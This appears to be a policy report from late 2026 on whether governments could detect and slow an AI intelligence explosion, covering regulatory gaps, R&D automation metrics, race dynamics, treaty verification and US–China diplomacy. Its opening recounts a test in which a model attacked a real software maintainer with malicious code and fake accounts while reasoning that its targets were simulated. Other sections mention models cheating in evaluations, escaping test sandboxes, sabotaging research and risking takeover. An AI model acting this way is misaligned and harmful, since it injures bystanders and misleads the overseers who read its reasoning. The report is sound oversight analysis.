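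During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, models showed the kind of behaviour AISI studies by taking action against real people who had nothing to do with the test (AISI, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI models also attacked real people or organisations. AISI concluded that nobody was harmed.

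The models could reach real people because AISI had left the test connected to the internet, with the cyber safeguards off. It should have known the risk. In March it had published a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of isolated test environments. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own test environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. On 21 July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

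AISI's researchers later reran the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently.

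Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to excuse an attack on the grounds that the model believed it was in a simulation. The belief may be a bad excuse, and the same model may use it outside a test. This false reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a company that reads the reasoning of the AI systems doing its research could see a harmless explanation for a harmful act.

AISI corrected itself faster than most governments do. The incident was public by 5 August, AISI described new security measures on 1 October, and it published its analysis of the causes on 23 October. It also said which security work was still unfinished. But AISI failed to contain a test even though it is one of the most skilled public evaluators in the world. A new agency with newly hired staff and only days to examine stronger models would be more likely to make the same mistake, and the consequences might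 be worse.

On 16 October, US agencies led by the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded with voluntary guidance for developers on how to isolate models during testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

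### The internal deployment gap

Agencies can test a model only if somebody gives them access to it. In an intelligence explosion, the most important model would be the one doing a developer's research, and the developer might never release it.

When a company sells a model, regulators can learn about it from users, journalists, outside researchers and rivals. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators have none of these sources for a model that only employees use. The internal version may also be more dangerous, because developers sometimes use "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with any request, and may let them edit the company's code or start training runs.

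Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules as of January 2026 and found three gaps, the first in what the rules cover. Many rules assume that a company develops a product and then deploys it, and most of their duties apply at deployment. A model that is building its successor is doing useful work, as a deployed product would, but is also part of development, so a company can plausibly call it research. California's and New York's laws mention models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively".

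The second gap concerns when a company must reassess a model. Suppose it does so in January, then spends February retraining the model a little each day and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company has no duty to report this if it judged each change minor. This would be a serious weakness in an intelligence explosion, because many small improvements could add up to several generations of progress.

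The third gap is that a regulator needs to know a powerful internal model exists before it can demand information about it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal law that would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is about as much access as any evaluator could want. But the bill bans only unapproved release, and Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of its other duties, without officials finding out.

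Companies reasonably object to opening their laboratories, because a leak from a regulator could give a competitor or a foreign spy valuable details of an unreleased model. Kwon and Casper accept this but note that nuclear and drug regulators already handle trade secrets. Deciding what should trigger an inspection is harder. A rule could apply to any model that a company relies on for important work, which targets the danger well but leaves officials dependent on the company's description of how it uses the model. Inspectors could more easily check a rule that applies once a model has used a set amount of computing power, but it might catch harmless uses and miss a dangerous one that needs little computing power.

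### Measuring automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would help officials interpret a developer's internal records if a government obtained them. Some track how much research AI does and how fast models improve. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap, since AI produces more work for people to review, or narrow it, since AI leaves detailed logs and can help with the reviewing.

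They suggest four measures for confidential reports to governments:

- **High-stakes decisions:** how far AI shapes choices such as whether to start a large training run.
- **Subversion:** how often AI systems sabotage experiments, hide misbehaviour or otherwise undermine the research, and how seriously.
- **Use of computing power:** how much goes to each research activity, including running AI researchers.
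- **Capital share:** computing costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research.

The last two are fairly easy to collect. If AI is replacing researchers, a company should use more of its computing power to run models internally and spend a smaller share of its budget on salaries. But the share spent on salaries would also fall if chips became more expensive. The number of researchers, another of the 14 measures, could make automation look less advanced than it is. People may become more valuable just before full automation because they do the few jobs that AI can't, so a company could still be hiring when an explosion was close.

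Reports on decisions and subversion would reveal more but are less reliable. Staff might play down how much they rely on AI, and a model that hid its subversion well would make the number of incidents look low. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore want officials to read the measures together. For example, officials would have good reason to worry if AI played a growing part in major decisions while defects in its work were increasing.

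Governments might receive only industry-wide totals, in order to protect secrets. This would be a mistake if the purpose was to detect an intelligence explosion, which could begin at a single company. If one of five equal developers sped up tenfold while the rest stayed the same, the average speed-up would be 2.8-fold, which an official could easily mistake for moderate progress everywhere.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some similar measures, including how productive their staff are and how often people intervene when AI agents do research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed a level at which these measures would trigger limits. It adds that the defect rate is a lagging indicator, because it includes a fault only after reviewers have missed it and someone has later found it. An agency could therefore have the right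 data and still not know when to act, unless legislators had set a threshold beforehand.

### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and the EU has the AI Act. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act is so similar to SB 53 that Kwon and Casper treat many provisions of the two laws as the same.

| Law | Start | What officials learn about internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents |
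|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Confidential summaries every quarter; developers must register | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | A general description of safety procedures; a detailed report once a model goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

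If research sped up tenfold, California's deadline would allow five months of progress at today's pace, and New York's would allow one. New York's deadline is better suited to an emergency, but both deadlines start only when something goes wrong. None of these laws would treat a tenfold speedup in a company's research as an incident if no accident occurred. Officials would have to spot the speedup in a quarterly summary, and by then up to 30 months of progress at today's pace might have taken place.

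The agencies might not spot an intelligence explosion. The California and New York laws require summaries of risk but not the data behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no way for either state to check that the summaries are accurate. California partly makes up for this by protecting certain employees who report dangers. New York's law doesn't protect them, but it requires companies to register, so officials at least know which ones to watch.

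Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law, SB 315, as the first in any state to require such audits. It takes effect at the start of 2027. An outside auditor could find that a company's summaries had left out something important, but a yearly audit would be far too slow to follow an intelligence explosion as it happened.

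The states' penalties are also light. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. The EU can fine a general-purpose AI developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

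### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The original text had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations and agreed on the law in December 2023. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on sale in August 2025 comply.

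The code of practice, which explains how a developer can comply, was also late. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, and it appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI. Rules for uses such as screening job applicants would start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices as late as August 2028. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. The proposal did not change the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so it does little to weaken Europe's response to an intelligence explosion. But it shows that dates fixed in law can slip when the supporting work falls behind.

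After a slow start, Europe has powers over AI developers that American legislators are still debating. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a set amount of training compute, which may be well before release. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law. If it suspects a serious risk, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand the access they need, including to source code. These experts could partly make up for the AI Office's shortage of technical staff.

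It is uncertain how far these powers reach inside a company. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering a model that a developer uses internally in the EU. The Act exempts systems built only for scientific research, but they argue that this exemption should not protect a company that uses AI to develop commercial models. No court has tested that reading, and a developer that used its new model only in California would have a strong argument that the Act did not cover it. The AI Office could threaten to keep the company's later products out of Europe. That is a serious threat to a business, but it might not deter one that expected to build superintelligence first.

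### Who could respond today

None of these agencies could be confident of noticing an intelligence explosion, which is the first step in responding to one. AISI has the best chance, through its tests and its work on companies' internal monitors, but it sees only what developers choose to share. CAISI has similar access through its testing agreements, but fewer staff. The AI Office can demand much more, but it has to know what to ask for. China's regulators can pressure companies informally, but they would not learn through the formal rules about a model in internal use.

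CAISI and AISI can advise, but other parts of government would have to decide. In the United States, that decision would fall to the White House, where one adviser's phone call stopped an order in May. The AI Office can make some decisions as part of the European Commission, but would probably take longer than China's leaders would.

The agencies differ most in their ability to carry out a decision. Without new laws, CAISI and AISI could only ask a company to stop. The AI Office could restrict a model in Europe but would struggle to halt research in America. The Chinese government could probably close a laboratory within days if it knew which one to close and wanted to do so. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the United States would have a comparable power, though a court could review its use.

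To correct its measures, an agency needs to be able to see their effects. AISI's handling of the July incident suggests that it would look for its own mistakes and admit them. CAISI could retest a model after a company had fixed it, as it could have done with ChatGPT Agent. But CAISI has no power to make the company cooperate, so it might have to trust the company's account.

Funding is the easiest limit to relax, but more money would not be enough. With eight times its present budget, CAISI could become roughly what AISI is now, a more skilled tester that still has no right to enter a laboratory or stop a training run. Legal power alone would not be enough either, because a Commerce Secretary with the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would still need to know when to use them.

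Agencies are therefore limited most by access in noticing an intelligence explosion and by law in stopping one. An agency can count on access only if companies have a legal duty to provide it. If companies had that duty, agencies would soon run short of staff. Placing six evaluators in each of five companies would take 30 of the 34 new positions in NIST's request, leaving four for all the other work the extra money was meant to fund.

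## How one state's delay or haste affects its rivals and safety

A government with plenty of inspectors and strong legal powers might still refuse to slow its AI companies because it feared a rival country would pull ahead. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A country that slows down alone loses ground to its rival, which may build the dangerous system anyway. But a country that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety work. Whether it can do so without being overtaken depends on how long the lead is and how fast each side is moving.

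### What a 90-day wait would cost

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. It also estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Both estimates compare released models, so the gap between companies' internal models could be larger or smaller. The example below assumes a four-month lead, the low end of the range for Chinese models.

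Suppose the United States adopts Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and the leading American company makes no progress while it waits but its Chinese rival carries on. If both companies otherwise advance at today's pace, a 60-day wait cuts the American lead from four months to two, and a 90-day wait cuts it to one. A second 60-day wait would eliminate the lead, and a second 90-day wait would put the American company two months behind.

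Assuming that all progress stops overstates the delay, because the company could continue its research with older models. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay accounts for this, and would leave half of the four-month lead.

Now suppose the American company is ready to advance at ten times today's pace while its rival stays at today's pace. If the American company waits 90 days, the rival catches up by three months. Once the American company resumes, it gains nine months of progress on its rival every month, so it regains the lost three months in about ten days.

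The rival might accelerate too. If both companies follow the path in Chan and colleagues' calculation, four months apart, the same lead gives a larger software advantage as progress speeds up. Four months after full automation, the leader's software is less than twice as good as its rival's, but it is about 23 times as good when the leader reaches the tenfold pace.

| Gap, in months of progress at today's pace | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
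|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies at today's pace | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Leader after one month at ten times today's pace, rival still at today's pace | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Both accelerating, when the leader reaches the tenfold pace | 20 | 13 | 8 |

In both accelerating cases, a leader that waits once ends up further ahead than it is now, but a miscalculation would also set it back further. If the American company waited five months in total, its rival would be a month ahead, and at the tenfold pace that month would equal about eight months of progress at today's pace. Officials also wouldn't know the true gap, so they couldn't be sure whether a 90-day wait would use up a three-month lead or leave four months of a seven-month one.

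### When the fear of falling behind misleads

The example assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. But lagging companies study the leader's published research and train their own models on its models' answers. Slowing the leader slows them too, to the extent that they depend on this. Theft is a bigger threat, because a country that steals the leader's best model closes the gap at once, however long it was. Better security could therefore protect an American lead more than a few extra weeks of research would.

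An advantage in chips could also let the United States wait longer without losing its lead. If compute limits how fast automated research can go, a country with fewer and weaker chips could not repeat the leader's acceleration four months later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced AI chip China can buy under licence. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions further, including on chips Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind".

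Bessent nevertheless wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. This is a good reason to give defenders the newest models quickly, but a weaker objection to Amodei's rule, which would still let a company use a new model to repair software.

A lead is also worth little to a country that can't control what it builds. Much of the disagreement about slowing down comes from different estimates of the danger of losing control.

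### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, estimated the danger of an AI takeover under different levels of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Each plan sets out what people concerned about the danger should do with a given amount of support. A fifth case, Plan E, covers a world where hardly anyone in power is trying to reduce it.

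| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Chance of this situation | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company uses its own lead | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
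| E | Almost no dedicated effort | None | 15% | 75% |

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, charbel raphael, multiplied the last two columns and summed the products to get a total takeover risk of about 38 per cent. More than half of it comes from Plan D, because that situation is likely and dangerous. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and especially into influencing the leaders and staff of AI companies.

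The differences between the rows are more useful to a government than the total. Moving from Plan D to Plan C cuts the risk by 25 percentage points. Moving from C to A cuts it by only another 13 and takes a decade and a treaty. If Greenblatt is roughly right, the first few months of serious safety work reduce the risk more than the years that follow. A 60- to 90-day wait is at the low end of what Plan C requires. But the figures are one researcher's judgements, and Plan C assumes a company whose leaders want to use the time well. A company that waited only because the law required it might reduce the risk much less.

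The same figures can show when waiting is worth the risk of losing the race. Suppose a government thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover, and that its companies are certain to win if they rush. Rushing carries a 45 per cent risk of takeover, so the chance of a good outcome is 55 per cent. Waiting reduces the takeover risk to 20 per cent but adds a probability s of losing to China, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.80 × (1 − s). Waiting is better if s is below 31 per cent.

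If waiting reduced the takeover risk from 10 per cent to only 8 per cent, the limit on s would be about 2 per cent. Two officials who agree completely about China can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause. An official who would rather see China build a safe superintelligence than have anyone lose control of one should accept a higher chance of losing in either case.

### Four courses of action

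A government could act early with its rival, slow down alone, wait for an emergency, or do nothing. These choices don't always affect safety the same way they affect markets or the risk of war.

| Course | Safety work | Market position | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early coordinated action | Years to develop tests and safeguards | Both countries' companies give up sales; their ranking changes little | Low while the agreement holds, high if it collapses |
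| One state slows alone | Months, up to the length of its lead | Its companies lose ground, and some customers may leave | Rival has less reason for sabotage, but a closer race |
| Late emergency action | Days or weeks, under pressure | Sudden losses; officials may favour some companies over others | High, because a rival may misread what is happening |
| No action | Whatever companies choose to do | Leader gains until an accident or a theft | Rises as the gap widens |

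Coordinated action gives researchers the most time, and neither country's companies lose much ground to the other's. But the governments have to agree before the danger is obvious, when officials are least likely to make concessions.

A country can slow down alone without negotiating. In the worked example, it can do this once and stay ahead. Slowing down may also calm its rival, which no longer sees the gap growing every week. But if the gap shrinks to a few weeks, companies on both sides may skip tests to finish first, which would undo some of the pause's benefit.

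Late government action can alarm rivals in a way that early action doesn't. Suppose the American government took over the country's leading AI laboratory at short notice because a model had shown signs of escaping control. Chinese intelligence would see soldiers at the data centres and officials moving staff to secure sites, just as it would at the start of a military project. China could respond by speeding up its own research or attacking the laboratory. If the laboratory had been using the unsafe model for research, it would also have to find out which of its newer systems the model had helped to build, and might have only days to do it.

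If neither government acts, safety depends on the companies, as in Greenblatt's Plans D and E. The leader's sales may grow for a while, but the trailing country would see the gap widen and might decide to sabotage the leader before it was too late.

### AI 2040's plan for a joint slowdown

The most detailed proposal for early coordinated action is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2040*, which announces the scenario, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, a joint slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

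In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* of the scenario, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. New training then stops around the world while negotiators work out permanent rules. Inspectors would probably enforce the stop by checking that data centres only run existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under the agreement.

*AI 2040* rejects a permanent pause because it would probably collapse within years or decades, possibly when international relations were worse, and because the longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to build superintelligence. If open projects keep advancing slowly, a cheater with 100,000 chips gains little by working in secret, but after a complete halt the same chips might put the cheater ahead of everyone.

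*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains how the two countries could agree without trusting each other. Each would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. About 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

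Kokotajlo also wants the two countries to be able to undo progress made under the agreement. If the agreement broke down, they would destroy the chips they had added since signing it. Each side could hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres, or both could build them in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Either country could then destroy the other's machines without attacking the other's territory.

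China might accept a guaranteed tie because it is behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that a tie suits a country that would otherwise probably lose. The United States has less to gain from a tie, so it would accept only if it worried more about catastrophe than about sharing first place.

Another objection, made in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that if the deal failed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. By then a single project might be able to reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who suspected a rival of trying would be tempted to go first. Someone who is almost certain that the present course will end in extinction would see this as a small additional risk. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, and expects limited computing power to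 prevent a software-driven explosion, could reasonably think that Plan A would create the danger it was meant to prevent.

Kokotajlo's switches would reduce this problem by removing the new chips, but researchers would keep what they had learned during the agreement. Each side would also have to believe that its switch would still work during a crisis. The plan is therefore safest if the agreement lasts until researchers know how to control a superintelligence, and riskiest if it fails late.

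MIRI's proposed treaty is stricter than Plan A, since it would stop dangerous advances until development can continue safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, accept that the United States would give up its lead, that verification might leak secrets, and that the AI industry would suffer. They think avoiding extinction justifies these drawbacks. A government that doubts the risk of extinction would probably disagree.

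### Checking that a rival complies

Neither agreement could work unless each country could detect cheating early enough to respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to detect cheating in AI development and use that requires thousands of advanced chips. A country that evaded one could still be caught by another.

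One method uses security features built into the chips, which could record or limit what the chips do. Two rely on separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the machines. The other three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers. An engineer who knew about a hidden data centre could reveal it even if every declared chip was being used properly.

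Inspectors would first have to match the chips factories had made against those each country had declared. They would then have to check what the declared chips were doing without learning commercial or military secrets. For example, a monitoring device could store an encrypted record of a training run, and a sealed computer that both sides trusted could repeat a sample of the work to check that the record was accurate.

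Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against people trying to defeat them. A government could use the same monitoring to control its own companies or citizens, so the system would also need safeguards against abuse.

A software-driven explosion would also make an agreement hard to verify, because better algorithms might make a secret project dangerous within a year, even if it was too small to matter when the countries signed. Countries would have to keep lowering the agreement's limits, and inspectors would need to follow research as well as count machines. Countries that wanted the option of such an agreement during an explosion would have to build and test the verification equipment beforehand.

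### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that countries restrain each other without a treaty. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI.

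If one country loses control of a superintelligence, the argument goes, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the others. Rivals would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Since every country would know this, none would dare to make an all-out attempt at superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state-led American project would typically end in extreme escalation.

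*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, particularly if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close. Because the threat applies to both sides, it would slow both. But the paper warns that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation, and that deterrence would probably delay AI progress rather than stop it. If developers learned to protect their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

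Timing is another difficulty with MAIM, because a country has to strike first, based on what it believes is happening inside a laboratory, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everybody can see. The American government struggles to learn how fast its own companies' research is moving, and a foreign government would usually know less, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Late in an intelligence explosion, eight weeks would be too long to spend confirming a warning.

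Sabotage might not work. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but a company can keep copies of its model elsewhere. Deterrence would be more reliable if each country let the other verify that it was not close to superintelligence, which would require some of the same monitoring as a treaty.

### What happened in simulated crises

Several groups have used games to study how people behave in an AI race. The largest published set is from *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 of these games, held over four years. Races tended to be destabilising. Players often made international agreements but then had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

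These findings are patterns that the people who ran the games noticed, not a count of outcomes. The designers also built in the possibility of extremely powerful AI and the conflict between corporate and national interests. The games therefore can't show how likely a race is. They are better evidence that people who see the need for an agreement may still fail to make one that lasts.

In a typical exercise of the roughly 25 behind *AI 2027*, around a dozen people play roles such as the American President, the Chinese leadership and the head of the leading company, and one of them plays the AI systems. The designers assume that AI research is about to become automated, so the exercise tests how people respond to an intelligence explosion, not whether one will happen. Because the exercises helped shape the scenario, the two are not independent evidence that officials would get involved late.

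RAND's *Infinite Potential* series has players act as senior American officials. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, they face large cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own is responsible. The players spent much of their discussion on who was behind the attacks, because the right response depended on it. An attack by a hostile state might call for threats or retaliation, but the United States might want that same state's help against a rogue AI.

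Players in such games risk nothing, so they may be bolder or more cooperative than real leaders. But the uncertainty in RAND's scenario is realistic. Investigators could trace the July break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents because OpenAI disclosed it. If agents from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have to decide within hours whether the attack was an accident.

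### Diplomacy up to December 2026

Governments discussed the dangers of advanced AI much more in 2026 than before. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

On 23 September France brought safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, to the Security Council, which had never held a meeting specifically about them. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

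Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building systems to verify what frontier models can do.

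The governments disagreed more. The French foreign minister said that AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026), says that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. The United States, Russia and China can each veto a binding resolution, so the UN Security Council is unlikely to impose limits on AI research soon.

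The two leading AI powers, the US and China, made more progress with each other. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

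On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks did not include a commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

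Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one limit, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this will work, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The limit would not apply to automated research in a civilian laboratory.

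China has long presented itself as the more willing partner. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). In April 2026 a Chinese envoy said that China supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance (Xinhua, *Envoy*, 2026).

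This position may reflect real concern, but it also suits a country that is behind. Limits on the most advanced models would restrict American companies first, and at the UN China could find many allies among countries that want more access to AI. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence that China wanted a mutual slowdown. The American government could test China's intentions by proposing inspections, but it would have to open its own data centres to them too.

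The incident channel could still be useful during an intelligence explosion. If the United States suddenly closed a laboratory, it could use the channel to tell China why before Chinese officials drew their own conclusions. For that to work, the two governments would have to decide beforehand what counts as an incident, who answers the call, and what evidence the caller should provide. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
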